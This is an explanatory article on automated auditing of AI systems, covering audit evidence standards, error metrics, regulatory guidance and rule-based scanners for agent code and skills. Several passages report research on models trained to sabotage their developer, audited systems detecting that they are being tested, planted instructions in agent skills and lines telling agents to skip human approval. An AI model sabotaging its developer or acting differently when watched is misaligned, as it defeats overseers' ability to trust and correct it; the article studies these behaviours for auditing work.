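# Automated auditing of AI systems and the reliability of machine-made audit judgements

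## What an audit of an AI system is and which parts machines can do

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of a claim about that system. The auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Software now does some of this work. Some programs apply fixed rules, for instance by searching an agent's files for known malicious code. Others use a language model to read records, run tests and reach a verdict. Both kinds of program are automated auditors, and the model, agent or component they examine is the audited system.

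Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the word "audit" to the Latin *auditus*, "a hearing", because Roman officials examined accounts by listening to them. He dates modern financial auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited statements. Shareholders could not watch the managers of a large firm at work, so they needed an outsider to check what the managers told them. People who rely on an AI system are in much the same position, and the European Union's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" of some high-risk uses (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026).

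People use "audit" loosely, and its meaning overlaps with those of related words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four terms. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or analyses a property of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is an assessment that a qualified party carries out, based on evidence, to give other people assurance.

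### A small example

Suppose an online shop runs a customer support agent and tells its customers that the agent never reveals customer data. That statement is the *claim*. Nobody can check it as written, because it has no time period and no definition of customer data. It surely also needs an exception that lets the agent tell a customer her own address.

So the auditor needs *criteria*. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines these as the requirements against which an auditor compares the evidence. Here the shop's policy can serve as the criteria. It lets the agent give out an address or an order history only to the customer concerned, and only after an identity check. The *evidence* is any verifiable information that bears on the criteria. The auditor picks September, so the evidence is that month's 20,000 support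 conversations and the log of the identity-check service.

In one conversation, a caller quotes a neighbour's order number and the agent reads out the neighbour's address, though the identity service logged no check. This is a *finding*, a single reported fact measured against the criteria. The *opinion* is the signed overall conclusion, in this case that the shop's claim did not hold for September. The *audit* is the whole process that leads to the opinion.

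A single leak disproves the claim that the system never leaks, but proving the claim requires checking every conversation. ISO tells auditors to work from samples because time and resources are limited. If five of the 20,000 conversations contain a leak and a person reads 200 at random, they have about a 95% chance of missing all five.

### What automated auditors examine

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending an email. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, returns the results to the model and usually records the run in a transcript, which contains the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and sometimes the model's reasoning.

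Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome. An agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An auditor who reads only the transcript therefore relies on the agent and its harness to report some facts accurately. The guide also treats the model and harness as a single thing to evaluate, so a new harness calls for a new audit even if the model has not changed.

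Automated auditors work on three kinds of material.

Before a run, the auditor reads the agent's code and configuration, including the list of tools it may call, its permissions and any third-party components. In the shop's case, the auditor might discover that the order-lookup tool returns anyone's record without an identity check. This shows only what the agent could do. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an email agent whose configuration includes an approval step and allows any recipient. An auditor can tell from the configuration that the agent may email anyone, but not whether a person approved the emails it sent in March.

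After a run, transcripts and the logs of other systems show what the agent did, to the extent that it was recorded. A monitor can also read these records while the agent is still working, though they are incomplete at that point.

*Behaviour under tests.* The auditor creates a situation instead of waiting for it to arise. In a common arrangement, one model plays the user and the surroundings, the audited system responds, and another model, the judge, scores the transcript. For the shop, the auditor could invent a thousand callers who all ask for somebody else's address. Social scientists have long used this method. Mökander describes an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under different names, and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks.

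Tests can cover situations that have not yet occurred, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, considers audits before deployment particularly necessary for rare or high-risk situations. Their weak point is realism. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that an auditor who invents an environment from scratch tends to leave contrivances and inconsistencies in it, from which the audited system can infer that it is being tested. A well-behaved answer is then weaker evidence of how the agent treats real callers.

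### Which steps software already performs

ISO's guidance covers an audit from first contact with the audited organisation to follow-up after the report. Five steps are enough for discussing automation: defining the claim, collecting the evidence, testing it, making a judgement, and signing the report.

Specifying the claim to be audited is still largely human work. Zhao asks for four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and a decision rule. A language model could draft all four for the shop, but someone there has to decide what the shop is promising.

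Collecting evidence is the most automated step, because the harness records transcripts as it runs the agent. In a behavioural test, the automated auditor also produces the evidence by choosing what to ask.

Testing means comparing the evidence with the criteria, item by item. A rule-based check might search every outgoing message for text in the format of a card number. Such a check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it misses anything its author did not foresee. For example, a search for address patterns would miss "the blue house opposite the bakery". A language model can catch that phrase, though it may judge the same transcript differently on a second reading. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers, a model auditor reads the whole run, treats the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims,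 and traces each reported number back to the execution that produced it.

The same auditor also scores each run from 0 to 10, and ordinary code converts the score into a verdict. Others leave the judging to people. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) divides the audit of a shopping assistant into six activities and gives only one, grouping finished reports, entirely to software. In three others, software suggests attacks, flags possible failures and drafts the report, and a person decides whether to accept what it produces. Only people read the assistant's replies during the session and decide at the end which failures matter.

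Park and colleagues then tested the arrangement with 71 auditors. With the software's help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The auditors also often accepted the software's assessments and drafts with little change. A step assigned to a person can therefore be done mostly by software, and readers can't tell whether this happened from the words "reviewed by a person" in a report.

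People still sign audit opinions, and professional standards determine who may do so. ISO defines an auditor as a "person who conducts an audit", so software is that person's tool. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested one person working with an automated auditing agent at Anthropic. Together they identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and wrongly accused neither of the two benign ones. The trial was small, with only five models, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

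### Why auditors want automation

The most obvious reason to automate parts of an audit is the volume of records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long. At two dozen pages each, they would fill about 150,000 pages. Everyday use can produce far more records, too many for any human team to read. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's automated monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and reviewed each within half an hour of its end.

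Experts are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents help them no more than none. Software can get through the million documents, but much of what an auditor would ask an engineer may not be in any document.

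The third reason concerns the auditing methods themselves. Researchers test a method by planting a known problem in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people make poor subjects for these tests because an auditor who has learned the answer cannot repeat the test, and there are too few experts to keep bringing in new ones. Researchers can restart a software auditor from the same blank state as often as they like. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 56 models with planted behaviours and 13 sets of auditing tools, and ran every combination 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Researchers can use repetition on this scale to measure how often a method succeeds, but it does not make any single verdict correct, because an auditor can make the same mistake in every run.

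### Right and wrong verdicts

Any auditor that flags problems can be wrong in two ways, and the two have different costs. Take 100 of the shop's conversations, and suppose that somebody has established beyond doubt that 10 of them contain a leak. An automated auditor reads all 100, with these results:

| | Auditor flags it | Auditor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No leak | 9 | 81 | 90 |
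| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that contain the problem, 10 of 100, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of real problems that the auditor flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of problem-free cases that it wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, 8 of 17, or 47%. This auditor catches most leaks, but more than half of the cases it flags contain no leak.

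Accuracy alone would not show any of this. The auditor is right in 89 of 100 cases, while a program that never flagged anything would be right in 90.

*F1* combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.59. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an auditor cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything. But F1 leaves out the 81 clean conversations that the auditor rightly passed, and it does not show whether the errors are mostly false alarms or missed cases. *RECLAIM* reports an F1 of 0.82 between its auditor's verdicts and those of human graders on 396 runs. An auditor with 82% precision and 82% recall would get that score, but so would one with 99% precision that missed 30% of the real cases, and the difference would matter a great deal to the shop.

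The table also assumes that the true answers are known "beyond doubt". In *RECLAIM*, one human grader scored each run, so 0.82 measures agreement with that person, who may also have erred. In most real audits nobody has filled in the true answers, so we have to ask both whether a machine verdict is right and whether anyone could check it. If the shop has deleted its September transcripts, an auditor's report of "no leaks" may be true, but nobody will be able to confirm it.

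## What auditing standards require of evidence

Financial auditors also cannot check their opinions against a known true state of a company's accounts, so their profession sets requirements for the evidence instead. An auditor may give a clean opinion only on "sufficient appropriate" evidence. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets out this requirement in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500, which many countries adopt with small changes. One such version is *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB).

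Auditing standards require evidence to be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). The auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", meaning that the risk of approving seriously misstated accounts is acceptably low, though never zero.

### Quantity, relevance and reliability

ISA 500 does not set how many documents an auditor must read. An auditor needs more evidence when a serious error is more likely and less when each item is of higher quality, and uses professional judgement to decide when to stop. However, XRB warns that obtaining more evidence "may not compensate for its poor quality". If the online shop's transcripts leave out what the order-lookup tool returned, an auditor who reads all 20,000 learns little more about that tool than one who reads 200.

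Relevance is the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, even a flawless August log from the identity service may not be evidence of what happened in September.

The reliability of audit evidence depends on its source, its form and how the auditor obtained it. Auditing Standard (AS) 1105 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which auditors of companies listed in the United States follow, applies the same test and explicitly ranks evidence. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. The company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them.

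Auditing standards generally treat evidence from outside the company as more reliable because outsiders have less reason to falsify it and the company has less opportunity to alter it. A finance director who wants to hide missing cash can alter the company's ledger but not the bank's, and the bank gains nothing from the deception. The auditor therefore writes to the bank and asks it to reply to her directly. Outside evidence can still be unreliable if the source knows little about the matter or only repeats what the company told it.

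Who commissioned the information also matters. ISA 500 distinguishes an "external information source", which provides information suitable for a broad range of users, from a "management's expert", whose work the company uses to prepare its accounts. A firm that publishes regional property prices is an external source for those prices. If the company hires the same firm to value its buildings, the firm is a management's expert, and the auditor must assess its competence and objectivity. By this reasoning, a laboratory that an AI developer hires to test its model is more like a management's expert than an independent source such as a bank.

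Auditors now often receive outside documents as files from the company's own systems. The PCAOB amended AS 1105 in 2024 to deal with this. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must find out where such information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. Agent transcripts have the same weakness. When a shop's agent calls an outside identity service, the reply passes through the shop's harness before it reaches the transcript, so the service's own log is better evidence of the reply.

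Enquiry is a weak form of evidence. Under ISA 500, it is ordinarily not enough on its own to show that a serious misstatement is absent or that a control works. An auditor who asks an agent whether it has leaked any data is making an enquiry. If the answer conflicts with a log, she has to investigate until she resolves the conflict. A refusal to answer can also be evidence, as in XRB's example of managers who refuse to confirm something in writing.

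### Occurrence and completeness

ISA 315, the standard on identifying the risks of misstatement, treats occurrence and completeness as separate claims. *Occurrence* means that the recorded events happened, which is false if the ledger contains a sale that never took place. *Completeness* means that the company recorded every event it should have, which is false if the ledger omits a sale.

Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To test occurrence, they start from an entry in the ledger and look for the delivery note that supports it. To test completeness, they start from the delivery notes and look for the matching entries, because checking the entries can't reveal a sale that nobody entered.

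An auditor can treat the shop's transcripts the same way. To test occurrence, she picks an identity check from a transcript and looks for it in the identity service's log. To test completeness, she picks entries from that log, or from the mail server's list of sent messages, and looks for the matching transcripts. If the harness failed to save 300 conversations in September, she could read every saved transcript and find no trace of the gap, but she might find it in minutes by starting from the mail server's list.

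ISA 500 requires auditors to obtain evidence, where necessary, of the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces. It also warns that some electronic records may be irretrievable after a time, so the auditor may have to ask the company in advance to keep them. If the harness is the only source of records, the auditor has nothing to check their completeness against, and some claims may be impossible to settle.

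### Assurance on matters other than accounts

Companies also ask auditors to vouch for things other than accounts, such as greenhouse gas emissions. The IAASB's general standard for this work is ISAE 3000, which covers assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial information. An auditor of an AI system who wanted to work under the profession's rules would probably start with that standard.

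ISAE 3000 sets conditions for accepting an assurance job. The subject must be identifiable, and people must be able to measure or evaluate it consistently. The criteria must be suitable and available to the report's readers. The practitioner must expect to get the evidence needed to support a conclusion, and that conclusion must go into a written report. The work must also have a rational purpose.

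The standards also define "suitable" criteria as relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them. The shop's policy on customer data comes close to meeting this definition, but "the agent is safe" does not, because two competent auditors could read the same transcripts and disagree about what "safe" covers.

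These conditions rule out some impossible audits before work begins. If the shop has already deleted its September transcripts and no other records would do, a practitioner has no reason to expect to get the evidence and should turn the job down. A software auditor that gives a verdict on whatever files it receives lacks this check unless someone builds it in.

ISAE 3000 also allows two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner states a positive opinion, for instance that the agent complied with the policy in September. For limited assurance, she does less work and reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the agent did not comply. Many automated audit reports are worded as if they gave reasonable assurance but rest on work closer to what limited assurance requires.

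### What the draft of August 2026 would change

IAASB (2026) published drafts of a new ISA 500 and two related standards on 5 August and asked for comments by 15 December. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for final texts, and the board proposes to allow at least 18 months before they take effect. The new rules would then first apply to accounting periods that begin around the middle of 2029. They could easily come later, since the board already had an advanced text of a revised ISA 500 in March 2024.

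*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), published by the Australian standard-setter AUASB, lists the main changes in the draft standards. Auditors must currently "consider" whether information is relevant and reliable, while the draft would require them to evaluate it. They would judge reliability by whichever of five attributes matter for their purpose: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. They would also have to support their view of reliability, either by testing the controls over the information or in some other way.

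Two of the proposals would matter a good deal for automated audits. Under the first, information would become audit evidence only after the auditor applies audit procedures to it, so merely holding a folder of transcripts would not be enough. Under the second, the IAASB would delete wording from another standard, ISA 200, about accepting records and documents as genuine, though auditors would still not need to consider the authenticity of every document.

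The companion draft, of ISA 330, deals with controls, a company's own safeguards against error, such as the shop's identity check. In narrow circumstances, the draft would let auditors respond to a risk by testing the control alone, without testing the transactions behind it. The control would have to reduce the risk to an acceptably low level, and the risk could not be significant. An auditor who considered leaks of customer data a significant risk would therefore still have to look at conversations.

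The ISA 330 draft also contains new material on whether automated controls operate consistently when they use emerging technologies. Auditors have traditionally tested an automated control on few cases, because a conventional program that handles a case correctly will handle identical cases the same way. A language model may handle identical cases differently, so an auditor testing a control that uses one has less reason to generalise from a few tests.

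The IAASB decided against rules for particular technologies. Guidance on what the draft ISA 500 calls "technological tools" would go into an appendix. The draft also adds no documentation requirements of its own, and the board asks in the consultation whether people support that choice.

### The British guidance on AI in audits

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, goes into far more detail in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026). The guidance is written for the technical teams in audit firms that build AI tools for auditing accounts, but much of it would apply equally to a tool that audits an AI system.

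The FRC describes three ways a tool can damage an audit. Its output may be deficient. A person may misuse sound output, for example by mistaking a summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of the whole contracts. Or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even though the tool works and everyone uses it as instructed.

Deficient output from a language model comes in five kinds. The right-hand column applies them to the online shop.

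| Error | Meaning | Possible case in the shop's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model invents information | The report cites an identity check that never took place |
| Omission | Something that belongs in the output is missing | The report skips one of the leaks |
| Distortion | The output misstates meaning, emphasis or implications | The report calls a neighbour's address "order details" |
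| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion does not follow | No leaks in the first week, so none in September |
| Inconsistency | Parts of the output conflict without good reason | Two identical conversations get different verdicts |

Errors can also arise between components. A small mistake in one step may grow in the next, or a long-running agent may compress its instructions so often that it ends up working towards a slightly different goal.

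The risk of a non-compliant method is the hardest of the three to see. The FRC notes that an AI procedure may cover a whole population, where a traditional one takes a sample, but give a less conclusive result for each item. For example, a model could read all 20,000 of the shop's conversations, while a person reads 200 closely. The FRC offers no formula for comparing the two and acknowledges that a numerical comparison may be impossible. The firm must use judgement and must not overstate what the AI procedure shows. It may accept a greater chance of faulty output if the procedure still lowers the overall risk of a wrong opinion more than the alternatives would.

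The remedies fall into four groups. Designers can split a task into steps, make the model cite numbered passages, have a second model review the first, and use fixed rules to check the format or arithmetic. The firm can certify the tool for a particular use after testing it on ordinary, unusual and deliberately difficult cases, and certify it again if an update materially changes its performance. The firm can also train staff and restrict which prompts they use. Finally, people can review the output, provided they are competent to spot errors and wary of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

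Auditors rely heavily on testing because they often cannot inspect a tool's inner workings. The IAASB's *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that suppliers typically withhold details of how they developed their products, and that this makes the heads of smaller firms reluctant to buy them. The FRC does not forbid such tools, but says a firm that cannot examine the training data or a component's logic may have to adjust its testing.

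### A worked example

An auditor checking a company's revenue usually tests a sample of its contracts. In one of the guidance's two examples, a hypothetical audit firm wants software to choose the riskiest ones.

The tool splits each contract into numbered passages. A language model then reads the contract and extracts anything that may signal risk. Some signals are plain, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term. Others need interpretation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer gradually, and the model assesses each of these with a separate prompt. Ordinary code adds the results into a risk score for each contract, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a set threshold.

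The firm identifies four possible failures: the prompt may ask for the wrong content, the model may fail to extract the right content, it may misjudge what it extracts, or the weights and threshold may be badly chosen. So the firm tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool. It includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model refers them to a person.

The auditor checks whether the tool's overall classification fits her understanding of the company, but nobody reviews it contract by contract. While testing the selected contracts, she also watches for signs that risky ones remain among the rest. In the FRC's other example, where a model summarises board minutes, the auditor must still read the minutes herself.

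The contract tool therefore depends heavily on its performance in certification, which the FRC calls "a good proxy" for performance in use. That holds only if the real contracts resemble the test contracts. Referral to a person also has a weakness, because it relies on the model detecting its own uncertainty. If the model confidently rates a dangerous contract as harmless, the contract drops out of the sample and a person may never look at it.

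The IAASB has begun its own four-part guide to what it calls AI-enabled tools, according to its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*. The first part, already available, explains what such a tool is, describes its life cycle, and separates the firm's duties from those of the team on a particular audit. The other three parts, on approval before use, on use and oversight, and on monitoring, should follow during 2027. The guide creates no new requirements. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that the board preferred guidance to rules partly because it can update guidance as the technology changes.

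### Whether a verdict is evidence

Suppose a language model reports that one of the shop's conversations contains a leak. Is that report evidence, or only a judgement about evidence?

ISA 500 defines audit evidence as information that the auditor uses to reach her conclusions, so under that definition an AI tool's report becomes evidence when she uses it this way. The FRC also allows for AI output that auditors rely on as evidence. But it says an auditor misuses a tool if she treats its risk assessment as a conclusion when the firm meant it only to inform her own judgement. Under the draft ISA 500, a tool's verdict would not be evidence until someone had examined it.

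The passage the verdict cites is in the transcript, where anyone can look it up, and is evidence in the ordinary sense. The classification of the passage as a leak is a judgement. How much weight that judgement deserves depends on how often the model has been right about similar cases.

If somebody has measured the auditor's error rates, its judgement becomes a kind of evidence, as a laboratory test is evidence of a disease. With the auditor in the earlier table, a flag raises the probability of a leak from 10% to 47%, and a pass lowers it to about 2.4%. Without measured error rates, nobody can calculate these probabilities, and the verdict is an opinion of unknown reliability.

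A pass is also harder to check than a flag. When the agent gives away an address, the model can cite the sentence, but no single sentence shows that nothing leaked, so a reviewer has to read the whole conversation to confirm a pass.

### What another auditor needs

ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained, and what conclusions and significant judgements it reached. The file must also identify the items tested and show who did the work and who reviewed it.

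In the contract example, the auditor records that she used the tool, why it was suitable, which contracts it selected, which risk signals they showed and what further tests she did. The firm keeps the remaining documentation about the tool centrally.

If a language model audits an agent, the audit would need somewhat more documentation. At a minimum, the auditor should keep the exact records the model read, the version of the criteria, the prompts, the model's version and settings, its full output, and any later changes a person made. The output matters most, because a rerun may not reproduce it and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. In practice, a second auditor will retrace the verdict by following its citations to the transcript.

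The FRC suggests that a tool could also show the chain of thought behind an output. This may help a reader interpret the result, but it is weaker support than a citation, because a model's stated reasoning can be plausible without matching how it reached the answer.

### Why a person signs

IAASB's *Use of Automated Tools and Techniques When Performing Risk Assessment Procedures* states that auditors must comply with the standards whatever tools they use. UK law requires a named individual, the senior statutory auditor, to sign the report on the firm's behalf. *AI related risks in audit*, published by the international accountancy body ACCA, cites a statement by the British accountancy bodies that AI tools do not reduce an accountant's personal responsibility.

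Investors who read an audit report cannot repeat the work, so they need somebody who will be penalised if it was careless. A regulator can fine an auditor or take away her licence, and a court can hold her firm liable, but neither can penalise a program in a comparable way. The prospect of a penalty also gives the person who signs the report a reason to doubt the tool, ask for more evidence, and sometimes refuse to sign.

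She can sign without having done any of this, and she may accept the software's assessments as readily as the auditors in Park and colleagues' trial often did. But signing makes her responsible for the opinion, which gives her good reason to want a file she could defend.

### Where the fit with AI is poor

The IAASB and the PCAOB wrote their evidence standards for audits of financial accounts. Their requirement that evidence be sufficient and appropriate also applies quite well to AI audits, but the conditions that make it work in accounting are largely missing there.

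The biggest gap between AI auditing and financial auditing is in the criteria. Accountants have spent decades agreeing on when a company may record a sale, and an auditor can look up the rule. There are no comparably settled rules for what makes an AI system safe. Developers often write their own policies, so an audit can show that a company followed its policy without showing that the policy was adequate.

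Auditors of AI systems also have fewer outside records to check than financial auditors do. Most entries in a company's ledger involve a bank, customer or supplier that keeps its own record. An AI agent that sends email or moves money also leaves records with outside parties, but one that only edits files on its developer's machines may leave no records outside the developer's control.

Financial auditors can also tolerate small errors. A misstatement matters to them if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, and they can add up minor ones in dollars to see whether the total is serious. An agent's mistakes have no common unit, and a thousand clumsy replies may matter less than one deleted database. An auditor checking a claim that an agent "never" does something can't tolerate even one exception.

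Annual accounts mostly describe a year that is over, and some AI claims, including the shop's claim about September, also describe the past. But people who ask whether a model is safe usually want to know what it will do next, perhaps after an update and in situations that may not resemble the tests. Evidence about the past supports such a forecast only on the assumption that the system and its uses stay much the same.

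Government rules and industry standards for AI cover some of these requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors. An AI management system is the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. Customers can therefore learn from a certificate that the shop has a process for handling leaks, but the standard does not specify which records would prove that an agent leaked nothing in September.

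Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include, among other things, the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not specify whether a log must contain every tool call, or how an auditor could tell that entries are missing. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

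*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's new law as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The first audits are due in 2028. Requiring annual independent audits does not by itself establish how independent the auditors must be or how much evidence they need, and AI safety has no evidence standard with the standing of ISA 500 for them to use.

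Short retention periods could leave auditors without the evidence they need. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A developer that kept its logs for only six months would have lost half the year's records by the time of an annual audit.

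## Rule-based checks for known threats

Rule-based checks mostly read an agent's code and configuration, though some also read logs. A working agent needs its code and configuration to run, so its operator still has them even if the transcripts are gone by the time an auditor asks. Antivirus programs have used similar checks for decades.

### How a rule is made

A rule's author starts with a threat that somebody has already described, works out what trace it would leave in a file, and writes a test for that trace.

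The simplest test searches for a pattern in text. The secret keys that programs use to log in to online services often start with the same few characters, so a rule can search an agent's files for those characters followed by a long string. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source scanner for agents with more than 40 patterns for such secrets. The scanner also checks how random the string looks, to distinguish real keys, which are close to random, from placeholders like "your-key-here".

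A *data-flow query* follows a value through a program. Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool copies whatever a customer types as an order number into a database command. A customer who types part of a command instead of a number might then see other people's orders. The query treats the customer's message as untrusted, traces it through the code, and flags the code if the message can reach the database command without passing through a check.

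A *threshold* is a limit on a number. The shop could flag any hour in which its log shows the agent opening more than 50 customers' records. The hard part is finding a quantity that rises with the threat. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested scanners on skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. One scanner raised an average of 11.7 alerts per harmless skill and 6.3 per malicious one, so blocking the skills with the most alerts would have tended to block harmless ones.

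### A rule for email permissions

Zhao's email agent works for a firm. It reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails the summary. It is allowed to write to any address, though its task involves only one outside lawyer.

To turn this into a rule, the author first states the threat. An agent with unlimited email access can send a confidential document to the wrong person, by mistake or because a document it read contained planted instructions. If the task names its recipients, the agent does not need to write to anyone else.

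The author then finds the relevant fields in the configuration (the list of tools, the addresses the email tool accepts and the description of the task) and writes a condition:

```
IF    the agent has a tool that sends email
AND   the task names one or more recipients
AND   the tool accepts addresses outside those recipients' domains
THEN  flag: "may email other domains; the task names only these recipients"
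```

Whoever writes the rule also has to decide what a missing setting means. If the harness treats an empty list of allowed domains as "allow everyone", the rule must do the same, or it will pass the most permissive configurations.

Before using the rule, she tries it on cases whose answers she knows. These are invented:

| Task | Tool accepts | Result | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to counsel@lawfirm.example | Any address | Flag | Yes |
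| Send the summary to counsel@lawfirm.example | Only lawfirm.example | Pass | Yes |
| Reply to customers who write in | Any address | Rule does not apply | Yes, the agent has to email strangers |
| Send the summary to our usual lawyer | Any address | Rule does not apply | No, this is a miss |
| Send the summary to counsel@lawfirm.example; the firm's mail server blocks all other recipients | Any address | Flag | Arguable, since the mail server already prevents the harm |

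The rule misses this case because it looks for an address, and "our usual lawyer" is not one. The author can add that phrase, but she can't list every way people refer to a lawyer. She should also make the rule report "does not apply" separately from "pass". Otherwise, readers will count the fourth agent as having passed.

### What rules do well

A rule always gives the same answer for the same configuration, so another auditor can easily check the work. When a rule flags a configuration, the developer can see which condition was met and on which line, and can then fix the setting or explain why the rule is wrong in this case.

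Rule-based checks are also fast. Zhang and colleagues' scanner, Agent Audit, reads 22,009 lines of code in 0.87 seconds, so a team can run it after every change and block any change that fails.

Rule-based checks do not interpret the text they scan, so an attacker cannot persuade them. A skill's claim that the security team has approved it might sway a language model, but a pattern search only compares characters. Attackers can still do something that no rule covers, but rules are useful alongside a language model because they do not share its particular weaknesses.

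### Agent Audit

Zhang and colleagues released Agent Audit in March 2026. Its 57 rules cover all ten categories of agent risk listed by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common weaknesses many security teams use. Ten rules concern the supply chain, meaning third-party components, nine concern misuse of tools, and nine concern identity and privileges.

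The scanner reads Python code and the configuration files that connect an agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. It gives each finding a confidence between 0 and 1. A problem in a function that the agent can call as a tool starts at 0.90, and one in ordinary code starts at 0.55. If the code appears to check its input first, the scanner multiplies the confidence by 0.20. It marks findings at 0.92 or above for immediate action, treats those from 0.60 as warnings, and hides anything below 0.30. A finding in a tool function that appears to check its input therefore drops from 0.90 to 0.18 and is hidden. Zhang and colleagues set the cut-offs by experiment, without a formal model.

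In a test on 22 code and configuration samples, Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws that experts had marked and raised six false alarms, for a recall of 95%, a precision of 87% and an F1 of 0.91. Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws and raised no false alarms, though the published counts for Bandit cover only 37 of the 42 flaws. Much of the difference comes from what the tools cover. For example, ten of the flaws were in MCP configurations, where Semgrep found none.

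This is a good result on a small test that the scanner's own developers built. They drew the samples from published vulnerabilities and known kinds of mistake, which are also what people write rules to catch. The test therefore shows that the rules catch the flaws they were written for, but it can't show much about flaws that nobody had yet described. The scanner has a rule in each of OWASP's ten categories, but that doesn't mean it catches most of the problems in any of them. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, checks other programming languages much less thoroughly than Python, and never runs the agent.

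### When the same words are harmless

A rule author can fix some misses by adding rules. Actions that are proper in one context and harmful in another are harder to handle, because the difference may depend on information the rule doesn't check.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research agents, gives a common example. A skill that reads a secret key and then contacts an outside service might be stealing the key, or it might be logging in to its own service with its own key, as many legitimate skills must. The library's maintainers list this pattern as a systematic false alarm. A scanner reported a critical problem in 11 skills, eight of which openly named such a key in their own headers.

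Rule-based checks have even more trouble with instructions in ordinary language. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million skills for lines that reduce human control, such as an instruction to act without asking. In their example, "push without confirmation" tells an agent to publish code without approval if it appears under the heading "Workflow", but forbids this if it appears under "Never".

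Sanko and Tian collected candidate lines with 36 patterns and then labelled a sample by hand. Only 13.3% of the candidates loosened human control, while 36.4% tightened it and the rest did neither. A rule that flagged every match would therefore have flagged safeguards more often than the lines that remove them. An existing Cisco scanner, running on rules alone, flagged only 1.6% of the loosening lines. It was designed to find attacks, whereas most of these lines just save the user from having to click "approve".

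Broad rules catch more threats but also raise more false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's default rules and YARA, a pattern-matching tool for malware, each caught 73 of 80 malicious skills. But Cisco's rules also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless skills, and YARA flagged 49.

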